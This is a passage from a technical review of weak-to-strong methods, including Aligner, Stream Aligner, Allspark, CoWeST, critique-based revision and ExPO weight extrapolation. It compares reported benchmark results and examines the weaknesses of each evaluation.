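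When Ji and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to critique and rewrite its own answers, helpfulness rose by 26.6% and harmlessness by 15.3%, compared with 17.5% and 26.9% when the 7B Aligner rewrote them. Self-revision needs no extra model but uses more of the large model's time, so Aligner may still take less compute.

On AlpacaEval, adding the 2B Aligner raised GPT-4 Turbo's length-controlled win rate from 55.0% to 58.3%. This is better evidence than the raw helpfulness scores because it corrects for answer length. But the judge was again a GPT-4 model, and GPT-4 had written many of the corrections that Aligner was trained on.

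### Who taught the corrector?

Ji and colleagues present Aligner as a case of weak-to-strong generalization because a 2B or 7B model improves much larger ones. But these small models learned largely from corrections written by larger models and people. GPT-4 wrote about 43% of the corrections, people wrote 27%, and the 70B Llama 2 chat model wrote 7%. Ji and colleagues kept original answers that already met their principles, which may account for the rest.

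The small corrector therefore applies judgements learned from much stronger sources. When it improves Vicuna or Alpaca, one explanation is distillation: it has learned how GPT-4 edits and applies this to weaker models' answers. When it improves GPT-4, it may be making the same edits GPT-4 already makes when asked. The self-revision result for helpfulness fits this explanation, since GPT-4 did better without the corrector. The results therefore don't show what a weak supervisor could achieve without help from a strong one, though this doesn't make Aligner less useful as a product.

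There are some good replies to this. The corrector improved drafts by GPT-4 and Claude 2 even though the original answers in its training data came from models of at most 33B parameters, so it had to generalise from the mistakes of weaker models to those of stronger ones. It also improved GPT-4's harmlessness more than self-revision did, although the two conditions aren't quite comparable because GPT-4 was given detailed rules and a critique when it wrote the training corrections. People also wrote over a quarter of the corrections. If the aim is for people to direct stronger AI, a small model that conveys human judgements to a large one would be useful, as a later section discusses.

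An experiment with a different dataset gives the defender better evidence. PKU-SafeRLHF contains pairs of answers that Alpaca wrote, with preference labels. Ji and colleagues trained a corrector to turn the worse answer in each pair into the better one, so it had no text from a strong model to imitate. They then used it to correct Alpaca's answers. The corrected answers beat those of an Alpaca model tuned with RLHF on the same data by 8.7% in helpfulness and 8.8% in harmlessness, and those of one tuned with DPO by 33.3% and 27.0%. So a corrector can learn something useful without GPT-4's edits. But Alpaca is also a 7B model and wrote both answers in every training pair, so this doesn't test whether such a corrector could improve a stronger model. Applying the same corrector to GPT-4 or the 70B Llama model would test the weak-to-strong claim much better.

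Ji and colleagues also trained large models on corrected answers, which changes those models' weights. Supervised fine-tuning on the 13B Aligner's corrections improved a 70B model's helpfulness by 8.2% and its harmlessness by 61.6%. Preference tuning was less reliable. Alpaca became much safer after DPO on the 7B Aligner's corrections, but its helpfulness fell by 51.3% because it learned to give cautious, uninformative answers.

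### Correcting one sentence at a time

Aligner can't start until the large model has finished, by which time an early mistake may have ruined everything after it. Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Stream Aligner*, have the corrector step in after every sentence:

1. The large model writes the next sentence.
2. The corrector reads the question, the answer so far and the new sentence, and either copies the sentence or rewrites it.
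3. The program adds the result to the answer, and the large model continues from there.

Each training example contains a question, the start of an answer, the next sentence and an improved version of that sentence. GPT-4, Llama-3-70B Instruct and the 110B Qwen1.5 chat model wrote the improved versions, so the doubts about Aligner's supervision apply here too.

The corrector only has to fix a wrong step, not the whole argument, because the large model can then do the rest of the reasoning. Unlike Aligner, however, this method works only if the large model's interface accepts a partial answer.

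In the main result from Lou and colleagues, a 2B corrector improved the 70B Llama 2 chat model's helpfulness by 41.2% and its harmlessness by 36.0%. Both figures come from the same round of correction. The scores after each round, numbered from zero, were as follows.

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 46.9 | 63.2 | 70.9 | 76.1 | 73.4 | 62.7 | 51.0 | 41.2 | 27.9 | 17.5 | 9.9 |
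| Harmlessness | −30.6 | −29.2 | −32.7 | 9.7 | −23.1 | −13.0 | −12.0 | 36.0 | 20.0 | 25.0 | 22.2 |

Harmlessness was worse than without correction in six of the seven rounds before round 7, then jumped by 48 points from round 6 to round 7. One more corrected sentence is unlikely to have made that much difference, and Lou and colleagues attribute the fluctuations to unstable evaluation. They attribute the later fall in helpfulness to answers becoming too wordy. Choosing the stopping point for helpfulness alone would mean stopping at round 3, where harmlessness had barely improved.

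Lou and colleagues compare these results with scores of 21.3% and 7.2% for Aligner. Ji and colleagues report the same scores for the 2B Aligner on HarmfulQA, but Lou and colleagues took their test questions from BeaverTails. The comparison may therefore mix two sets of questions.

The mathematics results are more convincing because they measure the change in accuracy, which depends less on a judge's preferences. On 700 problems, an 8B corrector raised Llama-3-70B Instruct's accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, or about 25 problems. A 70B corrector was only slightly better, adding 3.6 points after 15 rounds and 4.1 after 20. Corrector size mattered more on the smaller Llama-3-8B Instruct, where an 8B corrector added 11.3 points and a 2B corrector added 6.1.

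The similar gains from 8B and 70B correctors suggest that the quality of the corrected answers came mostly from the large model, though both correctors may instead have learned about as much as they could from the training corrections. Lou and colleagues also report that a 2B corrector working sentence by sentence matched a 70B Aligner on this task, which supports their claim that a corrector can be less capable if it corrects early.

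With Aligner, users see nothing until the large model has finished its draft. Lou and colleagues found that the first token took ten times as long to appear with Aligner as with Stream Aligner, which also took 20% less time per token.

*Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) also keeps a smaller module separate from the large model, but treats correction as importance sampling instead of having the module rewrite text. Importance sampling means drawing samples from one distribution and reweighting them to match another. The method decodes token by token, again to shorten the wait for the first word.

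### Right answers made wrong

Wins minus losses, or a change in accuracy, can hide a lot of damage. A corrector that repairs ten answers and spoils nine gets the same score as one that repairs a single answer and leaves the rest alone. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, separates the two effects. If p is the share of answers that are right before revision, c the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and γ the share of right answers that it spoils, then

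change in accuracy = (1 − p)c − pγ

Revision raises accuracy only if c, the share of wrong answers it fixes, is greater than γ · p/(1 − p), where γ is the share of right answers it spoils and p is the starting accuracy. At a starting accuracy of 75%, c must be more than three times γ. At 95%, it must be more than 19 times γ, so a corrector that spoils 1% of right answers has to fix over 19% of the wrong ones to raise accuracy. This makes strong models hard to improve by revision, because more of their answers are already right and can be spoiled.

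Ji and colleagues and Lou and colleagues report only net effects. Other researchers have measured the rates, but mostly for models revising their own answers. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) tested two revision methods on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CoVe has the model check its draft by asking itself questions, and RARR looks up evidence. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open models on reading comprehension (BoolQ), arithmetic word problems (GSM8K) and causal inference. The last column below, calculated from the rates, gives the starting accuracy above which revision at those rates would do more harm than good.

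| Model and test | Starting accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, CoVe | – | 40.8% | 7.5% | 84% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, RARR | – | 47.1% | 4.5% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | 80% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | 92% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 91% |
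| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% |

The 8B Llama model changed nearly a fifth of its right answers to wrong ones but still gained 25.5 points, because so few of its original answers were right. Phi-4 did this to only 2.5% of its right answers and ended up slightly worse. The break-even figures are only a guide, since the rates would change on easier or harder questions. On BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models Zhang tested.

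A small corrector working on a stronger model's answers might do better or worse than this. One of Reitich's experiments is close to that case, though it has no trained corrector. On 500 arithmetic problems, Llama 3.2 was right 83.8% of the time and a Mistral model 34.6%. When Mistral solved the problems again, this time given Llama's worked solutions, its accuracy rose to 85.2%, slightly above Llama's own. So a much weaker model passed on a stronger model's answers without much net damage. Reitich counts changes from Mistral's original answers, which doesn't show how many of Llama's right answers Mistral changed to wrong ones.

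Reversing the roles did far more harm. After reading Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but replaced 114 of its 419 right answers with wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. This suggests a risk for the methods in the next section, in which a small model critiques an answer and the large model revises it.

One way to avoid spoiling good answers is to train the corrector to copy, so that it can leave them unchanged. Another is to decide beforehand which answers to revise. Zhang trained classifiers to make this decision from features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. On BoolQ, revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only those the classifier picked raised it to 86.0%. On causal inference, revising every answer raised a 30B Qwen coding model's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while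 revising only those the classifier picked left it at 56.1%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because it isn't clear from the records that all the classifiers were tested on data they hadn't been tuned on.

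## Can a small model help by writing part of the large model's reasoning or prompt?

A corrector writes the final answer, so that answer can only be as good as the corrector's writing. In this section's methods, the small model instead goes first, writing text that goes into the large model's context, and the large model writes the final answer.

The program can insert the small model's text into the large model's answer or reasoning, and the large model then continues as if the text were its own. Alternatively, the program can put the text in the prompt, labelled as a draft or a critique, which makes it easier for the large model to disregard.

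### Drafting the opening

In Weak-to-Strong Decoding, a method by Song and colleagues, a small tuned model drafts the start of a large base model's answer. Two preliminary experiments suggested that help matters most at the start, because base models can continue good answers that they would seldom begin themselves. In the first, the researchers took the first 100 tokens of good answers to over 700 prompts and had large base models write nine openings of their own for each prompt. The base models then completed all the openings, and a reward model scored the results. The good openings tended to lead to better answers, but the base models assigned them no higher probability than their own. The second experiment measured how well the base models could predict the next 50 tokens at each point in a good answer. Prediction improved as the models were given more of the answer, and it improved fastest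 near the beginning.

The drafter, Pilot-3B, writes up to 512 tokens. The large model reads the draft and computes the probability it would have given each token. The program then finds the first point where the geometric mean of the last six probabilities reaches 0.8:

[P_L(tokenᵢ₋₅) × … × P_L(tokenᵢ)]^(1/6) ≥ 0.8

The program cuts the draft there, and the large model writes the rest. For example, if the six probabilities are 0.90, 0.95, 0.60, 0.99, 0.90 and 0.97, their geometric mean is 0.87 and the large model takes over. If the third were 0.10 instead, the mean would be 0.65 and the program would keep more of the draft.

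This rule cannot reject a draft. When an opening is unlikely according to the large model, the program takes more of it. Song and colleagues warn against using a very weak drafter, because a nonsensical opening would mislead the large model.

The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval. Aligner is the corrector from the previous section, and URIAL puts carefully written example answers in the prompt.

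| Large base model | Unguided | Aligner | URIAL | Drafted opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 2.5 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 20.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2.5 | 4.7 | 9.8 | 23.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 3.3 | 4.1 | 9.0 | 23.3 |

These gains are large, but some may come from Pilot-3B's own writing. The comparison includes no results for Pilot-3B alone. A stricter switch rule, which has the drafter write more of the answer, raised the AlpacaEval score considerably. Several of the other tests limited answers to 512 tokens, so the drafter could have written them in full. The large model does contribute something, since bigger Gemma models gained more from the same drafter. Pilot-3B had also learned from preferences among answers, some of them from tuned 27B and 70B models, so, like Aligner, it passes on some of what larger models had learned.

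On mathematics and code, the three large models' scores stayed the same or rose by up to about three points with the drafter, even though preference tuning had lowered Pilot-3B's own scores on both. The switch comes early on mathematics problems, so the drafter has little chance to do harm or pass on skill. Pilot-3B solved 77.3% of the arithmetic word problems and Gemma-2-2B solved 33.6%, but Gemma-2-2B with Pilot-3B's openings solved only 39.1%.

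The large model seems to pick up mostly a style. In 100 AlpacaEval answers, Song and colleagues found that 57% of the switches came inside a detailed answer, such as a structured one, and 33% came while the draft was still analysing the question. The method also adds little or no time, taking 0.84 to 1.03 times as long per token as the large model alone in a timing test on 20 prompts.

### Taking turns in the reasoning

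Liang and colleagues' Allspark lets the small model contribute throughout the reasoning and trains it specifically for that job. Training uses only small models:

1. The developers make two copies of a small model. One stays frozen, and the other is the partner they will train.
2. The frozen copy starts reasoning about a problem. The two copies then take turns adding a passage, each reading everything written so far.
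3. The frozen copy writes the final answer, which earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the partner's passages more likely if the attempt did better than average for that problem, and less likely if it did worse. The frozen copy's passages and the final answer don't count towards the training loss.
5. After training, the developers freeze the partner and replace the other copy with a larger model, which also stays frozen.

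In an experiment with Alibaba's Qwen3 models, each problem had 32 attempts. The training signal for an attempt was its reward minus the average of the 32 rewards, divided by their standard deviation. If 8 of the 32 attempts succeed, each success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Every token the partner wrote in an attempt got the same signal, so training didn't identify which passage helped.

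The partner never has to solve the problem. The value of a passage z, written after text h, is the chance that the final answer turns out right:

Q(h, z) = E[R | h, z]

During training, the expectation is over continuations written by the small frozen copy, but at inference a larger model writes the continuation. The partner therefore learns what helps a small model and may not learn what helps a large one. This is a version of the mismatch from the log-ratio section.

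Liang and colleagues trained a 1.7B partner and tested it with 1.7B and 4B models on 128 mathematics and 128 logic questions. They compared it with an untrained 1.7B model and with one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning to solve problems alone.

| Model giving the answer | Partner | Mathematics | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 81.3 | 73.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Ordinary training | 88.2 | 71.8 |
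| Qwen3-1.7B | Allspark training | 89.8 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | None | 96.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | Untrained | 93.0 | 79.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary training | 89.8 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Allspark training | 96.1 | 82.8 |

Ordinary training raised the 1.7B model's own mathematics score from 81.3% to 89.8%, but made it a worse partner for the 4B model than it had been before training. This suggests that being useful to another model is a different skill from solving problems. However, the Allspark partner had practised continuing half-finished reasoning it hadn't written, and the ordinarily trained model hadn't, so part of the difference between the two may be familiarity with the format.

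The table is weaker evidence that the partner improves a stronger model. With the partner, the 4B model got one fewer mathematics question and two more logic questions right than it did alone. That is no measurable change, although this partner did avoid the losses that the other partners caused. The results come from one training run per method and one sampled answer per question. Liang and colleagues also used the same questions to choose which version of the partner to keep, with the 1.7B model answering. For the partner and the 1.7B model, the paper reports mathematics scores of both 89.8% and 93.0% (119 out of 128) without explaining the difference.

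In their records of individual attempts, the partner sometimes helped the 4B model and sometimes misled it. One problem asked for the area of an octagon whose corners divide a square's sides into thirds. The 4B model alone gave 526.5. With the partner, it was unsure about the geometry until the partner suggested treating the octagon as a square with its corners cut off. It then subtracted the four triangles and got the correct area, 567. In a programming task about spelling out numbers, the 4B model alone passed all 200 tests. With the partner, it failed because the partner wrote a list of the words for the tens with a blank entry at the start, and the 4B model then wrote code that assumed there was no blank. The program printed "eighty-nine" for 99.

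### Allspark with much larger models

The larger experiment used ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new one. The partner was Inkling-Small, a 276B model from Thinking Machines Lab, and the larger model was the 975B Inkling. Training rewarded a fully correct grid and gave a little credit for the share of correct cells. The second half of training also penalized reasoning beyond 5,000 tokens.

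Liang and colleagues tested the pair on 96 puzzles, with three attempts per puzzle at each of four settings for how long the models should think. Inkling's best score was 78.1% alone and 81.6% with the partner, a gain of ten correct attempts out of 288. An earlier check, done halfway through training with one attempt per puzzle, shows how much the partner's training matters.

| Model giving the answer | Alone | Untrained partner | Trained partner |
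|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling-Small | 60.4 | 60.4 | 70.8 |
| Inkling | 75.0 | 66.7 | 76.0 |

As with Qwen, an untrained partner made the stronger model perform worse. After training, the partner no longer did harm, but by that stage it had helped Inkling solve only one more puzzle. It helped Inkling-Small, which is similar to the model it had trained with, solve ten more.

The same partner also improved models from other developers without further training. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 gained 11.5 percentage points. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra gained 17.7 points in its medium thinking mode and 5.2 in its full mode.

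These gains look more impressive than the Inkling result, but the comparison favours the guided models. When a guided model reached the reasoning limit, the evaluation program ended the reasoning and prompted the model for an answer. An unguided model had to stop reasoning and start its answer by itself, and would score nothing if it ran out of space first. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the forced answer rather than from anything the partner wrote. Giving the unguided models the same prompt to answer would show how much.

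The 96 puzzles came from the benchmark's public training split. Liang and colleagues kept them out of the partner's training, but the models' developers may have trained on them earlier. This study also had only one training run, so another run might produce a better or worse partner.

Guidance also costs more than the length of the text suggests, because each model has to read what the other wrote. Kimi's attempts were 7.7% shorter with the partner, but Liang and colleagues estimate that they cost 21% more. They estimate that the partner raises Inkling's cost by between 42% and 82% at the same thinking setting. Using the partner was slightly better than spending the extra money on more thinking by Inkling alone, since Inkling scored 79.2% with the partner at about 6.1 cents per attempt and 78.1% alone at about 6.2 cents.

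### Training a drafter on whether its drafts help

Allspark trains its small model without the large model it will later help. CoWeST, the method in *Synergistic Weak-Strong Collaboration by Aligning Preferences* (Jiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), instead uses the large model's results to train the small one.

The small model, an 8B Llama 3, was first tuned on a specialised task. For each training question, the large model answered alone, and the small model wrote five drafts, each with an explanation and an answer. The large model then answered again, once with each draft in its prompt. An evaluator model that could see the correct answer scored all the results from 1 to 10. A draft counted as good if it raised the large model's score above what it got alone, and as bad otherwise. The small model was then trained with DPO to prefer the good drafts.

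A draft counts as good if it leads the large model to a better answer than it would give alone. A correct draft therefore does not count as good if the large model would have been right anyway, and a partly wrong draft still can. Training pairs a good draft with a bad one for the same question, so it excludes questions where every draft helped or none did.

The large model was GPT-4 for counterfactual and medical questions, and GPT-3.5 Turbo for judging the safety of replies in a conversation. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with results for the large model alone taken from its best prompting method.

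| Task | Small tuned model alone | Large model alone | Large model with drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual questions | 69.7 | 61.5 | 75.9 |
| Medical exam questions | 73.1 | 73.0 | 75.1 |
| Safety of replies | 64.3 | 39.0 | 68.3 |

The combination beat each model alone on every task. But the small model alone already did at least as well as the large one, and far better at judging replies. Because the small model is a specialist advising a generalist, the relevant gain is the combination's improvement over the small model, which is 2 to 6 points. The results don't show whether drafts from a worse solver would help. Jiao and colleagues also found that training the drafter to be useful, rather than only to do the task, improved the combined scores on all three tasks.

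In the prompt, they describe the draft as the output of an expert model and instruct the large model to use it if it seems helpful and correct, and otherwise to rely on its own knowledge. The large model can therefore ignore bad advice, which is an advantage over having a small corrector write the final answer. But models don't always ignore bad advice, as Reitich's experiment with Llama 3.2 in the previous section showed. A later section covers how well models recover from misleading reasoning.

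### Criticism from a weaker model

A small model may be able to give useful feedback on an answer without offering a solution. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* that the small model only has to point the large one in a helpful direction, for example by noting a missing condition or a case worth checking. In their tests, the large model answered, the small model criticised the answer, and the large model revised it.

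| Test | Critic | Large model | Alone | After criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | Phi-4, 14B | 50.5 | 52.0 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | Phi-4-mini, 3.8B | Phi-4, 14B | 61.6 | 72.1 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and 2025) | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 71.7 | 75.0 |

In the mathematics test, the critic solved only 40% of the problems itself, so it was clearly the weaker model. But the gain there was two problems out of 60, and the gain in science was also small. Only the gain in following instructions was large.

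The experiment lacks an important control, in which the large model revises its answer without a critique. A model that sees its first answer again may notice that it broke an instruction without being told. Another test by Jin and colleagues suggests that this explains much of the result. They sampled 16 answers to each question and had the large model revise all of them using a single critique. The best critique was one that had corrected a wrong answer, and the worst was one that had made a right answer wrong, where such critiques existed. The scores below count a question as solved if any of the 16 final answers was right.

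| Test | No criticism or revision | Worst critique | Random critique | Best critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 77.8 | 88.0 | 88.5 | 90.9 |
| Graduate-level science | 83.8 | 83.3 | 87.4 | 92.4 |

On instruction-following tasks, even critiques that had turned a right answer wrong left the score ten points higher than it was without revision. Most of that gain probably comes from having a second try. On science questions, the content of the critique mattered much more, and the worst critiques eliminated the gain. Picking the best critiques this way requires the answer key, so it can't be done in practice.

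Jin and colleagues then changed the large model's weights by training it to answer as it would after reading a useful critique. Its average score on following instructions rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On science questions held out from training, it rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% and ended at 39.3%. The procedure decides which critiques were useful by checking whether the revised answer is correct, so it is hard to apply to questions that people can't mark, where they most want to use it.

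### Learning from small models' mistakes

A small model's errors can help a large model answer a question the small model has never seen. In *CritICL* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026), small models first attempt about 15,000 mathematics questions five times each. GPT-4o-mini labels the type of mistake in every wrong solution, such as misreading the problem or skipping a logical step, and writes a short critique. The questions, wrong solutions and critiques form a library.

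When a new question arrives, the program puts up to five examples from the library in the large model's prompt. The static version picks examples of the mistakes that small models in the same family make most often. The dynamic version first prompts the large model to predict its likely mistakes on the question, then retrieves examples of those. The static version did slightly better overall and needs only one call to the large model.

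Wu and colleagues tested whether the type of mistake matters by changing what went into the prompt. These are the results for Qwen2.5-72B, with mistakes made by Qwen models of 1.5B to 7B parameters.

| Added to the prompt | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Five fixed correct solutions | 93.8 | 80.5 |
| Correct solutions retrieved for the question | 94.2 | 81.1 |
| Small models' wrong solutions, no critiques | 94.3 | 81.0 |
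| Critiques not matched to types of mistake | 94.4 | 81.4 |
| Critiques retrieved with shuffled labels | 94.5 | 81.6 |
| Critiques of the family's usual mistakes | 95.4 | 84.0 |

Critiques alone helped a little, but most of the gain came from matching them to the usual mistakes. The small models supply only the mistakes, which GPT-4o-mini has to recognise and explain, so the method also depends on a capable critic.

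Taking a majority vote over five solutions scored 95.0% on GSM8K and 83.2% on MATH, almost as high as using critiques. Only the difference on MATH is statistically significant. The stronger argument for CritICL is that the large model generates less text. On MATH, it wrote about 300 tokens per question with critiques and nearly 1,600 with voting, although the critiques make the prompt long.

Some of the reported numbers are inconsistent. The paper describes one deterministic answer per question, so on a 30-question AIME contest the score should be a multiple of 3.3 points, but the 72B model's scores are 26.5% and 24.6%. The paper also gives two different MATH scores, 67.2% and 76.1%, for Llama-3.1-70B with critiques of small Llama models' mistakes. Comparisons within one table may still be sound, but these figures need checking before anyone relies on small differences.

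Critiques of mistakes made by small Qwen models helped Qwen2.5-72B more than critiques of mistakes made by small Llama models. The ranking of common mistakes in the small Qwen models correlated at 0.91 with the ranking in the 72B model, compared with 0.46 for the small Llama models. Critiques of the Llama models' mistakes still raised the 72B model's MATH score from 80.5% to 82.3%, about half the gain from critiques of the Qwen models' mistakes.

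## Can a stronger model be extrapolated from the weights of two weaker ones?

ExPO, the weight extrapolation method of Zheng and colleagues, edits a model's weights once, whereas the methods so far add a small model's scores or text to a large model's. Its "weak" models are less aligned checkpoints of the same size, so no small model guides a large one. The conference version of the paper, *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), dropped "weak-to-strong" from its title. This comparison includes ExPO because its effect is close to that of adding a logit offset.

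### Continuing along the same line

Researchers sometimes average the weights of two models tuned from the same starting point, and the average usually performs somewhere between the two. Zheng and colleagues turned this around. Suppose the tuned weights θ₁ are themselves an average of the untuned weights θ₀ and those of a better model that nobody has trained. Continuing along the line from θ₀ through θ₁ would then reach the better model:

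θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

If θ₁ were two-thirds of the way to the better model, the right α would be 0.5.

To argue that a better model lies on this line, they write Ω(θ) for how well aligned a model is and Δθ for θ₁ − θ₀. A first-order expansion gives

Ω(θ₁ + αΔθ) ≈ Ω(θ₁) + α ∇Ω(θ₁) · Δθ

The gradient ∇Ω(θ₁) points in the direction in which alignment rises fastest. Extrapolation helps if alignment is still rising along Δθ when training stops and the step is small enough for the gradient to predict the change in alignment. It's not enough that θ₁ is better than θ₀, because alignment could have peaked between them. Zheng and colleagues expect training to stop short of the peak because the KL penalty limits how far the model moves and preference labels give it only a sparse, noisy signal.

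The step can go too far. For example, let t be the position on the line, with the untuned model at t = 0 and the tuned one at t = 1, and suppose that Ω = 3t − t². Ω then rises until t = 1.5 and falls after that.

| α | Position t | Alignment predicted from the slope at t = 1 | Actual alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.25 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
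| 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

An α of 0.5 is best, an α of 1 gives no improvement, and an α of 2 undoes all the improvement from tuning. If training had already reached t = 1.5, any extrapolation would make the model worse.

### The link to logit addition

The same expansion works for individual logits. Let h₀, h₁ and h₂ be a token's logits in the untuned, tuned and extrapolated models. If logits change in a straight line as the weights move, then moving 1 + α times as far changes them 1 + α times as much:

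h₂ ≈ h₀ + (1 + α)(h₁ − h₀) = h₁ + α(h₁ − h₀)

This is the logit-addition formula, except that the tuned model replaces the large one and its own two checkpoints replace the small pair. It multiplies the log-ratio between the checkpoints by 1 + α, up to a constant shared by all tokens. If tuning made one word 1.5 times as likely relative to another, an α of 1 makes it about 2.25 times as likely.

In terms of the implicit reward, multiplying the log-ratio by 1 + α is like tuning again with the KL penalty β reduced to β/(1 + α). *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) uses this correspondence to try different penalties without retraining, by mixing the two checkpoints' logits during generation. Running both models doubles the time and memory needed. Weight extrapolation approximates the same result with a single model.

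The approximation becomes inaccurate when logits don't change linearly along the line through the two checkpoints' weights. If a logit has constant curvature c along that line, the formula is off by α(1 + α)c/2, which is 0.375c when α is 0.5 but 325c when α is 25. The curvature depends on how far tuning moved the weights, so a large α is less risky when the two checkpoints are close together.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, provide some evidence that the curvature can be small. They studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether each answer is right. They fitted a straight line to each weight's value over training, and another to the log-probability of each token in a fixed set of texts. Across 12 training runs, with models of up to 32B parameters, the lines explained a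 median of 73% to 87% of the variation in weights and 73% to 84% of the variation in token log-probabilities. A layer multiplies changing weights by changing inputs, which should add a curved term to its output, but this term was small in the layer they examined.

Supervised fine-tuning was much less linear, at 43% for weights and 34% for tokens, though that run used a learning rate 1,000 times higher than most of the others. Wang and colleagues did not test preference tuning with DPO, which produced many of the models in the ExPO experiments.

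### Results on twelve open models

Zheng and colleagues applied ExPO to 12 publicly available models of 1.8B to 70B parameters, all tuned on preferences with DPO or reinforcement learning. The table shows six of them. The win rates are from AlpacaEval, and the last column gives accuracy on arithmetic word problems (GSM8K).

| Model | α | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
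| Zephyr-7B-alpha | 0.3 | 6.7 → 10.6 | 10.0 → 13.6 | 14.0 → 28.3 |
| Starling-7B-beta | 0.5 | 26.6 → 29.6 | 25.8 → 26.4 | 66.6 → 65.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, iterative DPO | 0.3 | 29.2 → 32.7 | 36.0 → 37.8 | 67.3 → 59.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.5 | 3.8 → 5.2 | 4.0 → 4.3 | 30.4 → 31.2 |
| InternLM2-20B | 0.5 | 36.1 → 46.2 | 24.9 → 27.2 | 61.3 → 62.8 |
| Tulu-2-70B | 0.5 | 15.4 → 23.0 | 21.2 → 25.7 | 62.6 → 59.4 |

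Length-controlled win rates rose for all 12 models, by 0.3 to 4.5 points. The smallest gains could be noise, but it's unlikely that all 12 would rise by chance. The average gain was 4.4 points before the correction for length and 2.1 points after it, so about half of the apparent improvement came from longer answers.

Zheng and colleagues also report a slight overall improvement on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, which they take as a sign that ExPO generally leaves a model's capabilities intact. But arithmetic scores rose for six models and fell for the other six. The Llama-3 model, which had the highest length-controlled win rate of the 12, lost nearly eight points in arithmetic. All 12 models improved on misleading questions.

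The two checkpoints have to be consecutive stages of the same training. When Zheng and colleagues extrapolated from a base model through its instruction-tuned version, quality fell. Extrapolating between two instruction-tuned models built on different base models could make the resulting model collapse. Extrapolating between two models tuned separately from the same base didn't help either, probably because alignment doesn't rise steadily along the line between them.

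### Less training data and longer answers

In a controlled experiment, Zheng and colleagues tuned one 7B model with DPO on different shares of about 61,000 preference pairs, then extrapolated each tuned model. The original model's length-controlled win rate was 8.7% before preference tuning.

| Share of preference data | α | Tuned | Extrapolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 9.1 | 14.7 |
| 10% | 8 | 10.4 | 16.3 |
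| 20% | 2.5 | 12.9 | 21.3 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 17.3 | 20.2 |

The extrapolated model trained on a fifth of the data beat the fully trained one by four points. But the fully trained model reached 20.2% when it was extrapolated too, and the 1.1-point difference between the two extrapolated models on 805 instructions could easily be luck. So ExPO may save a good deal of preference data, but there is little sign that training on less data gives a better final model.

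The 40% model did surprisingly badly. Zheng and colleagues suspect that it had learned to write long answers, since the preferred answers in the data average 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277. Even a very small α made its answers much longer, without a lasting improvement in quality. They saw a similar pattern when they trained on the 20% share for more epochs or at a higher learning rate. Extrapolation amplifies whatever the model learned in tuning, including a tendency to write long answers. Length doesn't fully explain the results in the table, though, because the model trained on all the data gained more from extrapolation than the 40% model did. They describe only one model per amount of data, so some of the unevenness may be due to chance.

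### Choosing how far to go

To choose α, Zheng and colleagues generated answers to a separate development set of instructions at several values and picked the value whose answers a reward model scored highest. None of the 12 public models had been trained with this reward model. The researchers tried values only up to 0.5, and seven of the 12 models did best at 0.5, so a larger α might have helped those models more.

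This procedure gives ExPO information that the original models didn't have. To address this, Zheng and colleagues trained the models from the data experiment on the 1,000 development examples, including the preference labels. This extra training raised the 5% model's reward score by 0.20, while ExPO raised it by 1.66. The fully trained model's score fell by 0.02 with the extra training and rose by 0.15 with ExPO.

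That addresses the complaint about the development data, but the reward model also adds information from its own training, which the baselines never received. A fairer comparison would use the reward model to choose the baselines' training settings as well. Zheng and colleagues did part of this by trying higher learning rates and more epochs on the 20% data, and none of those models scored as well as the extrapolated one. But they did not vary β, which sets the strength of the KL penalty, and weakening that penalty is the training change that most resembles extrapolation.

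### Adding contrastive decoding

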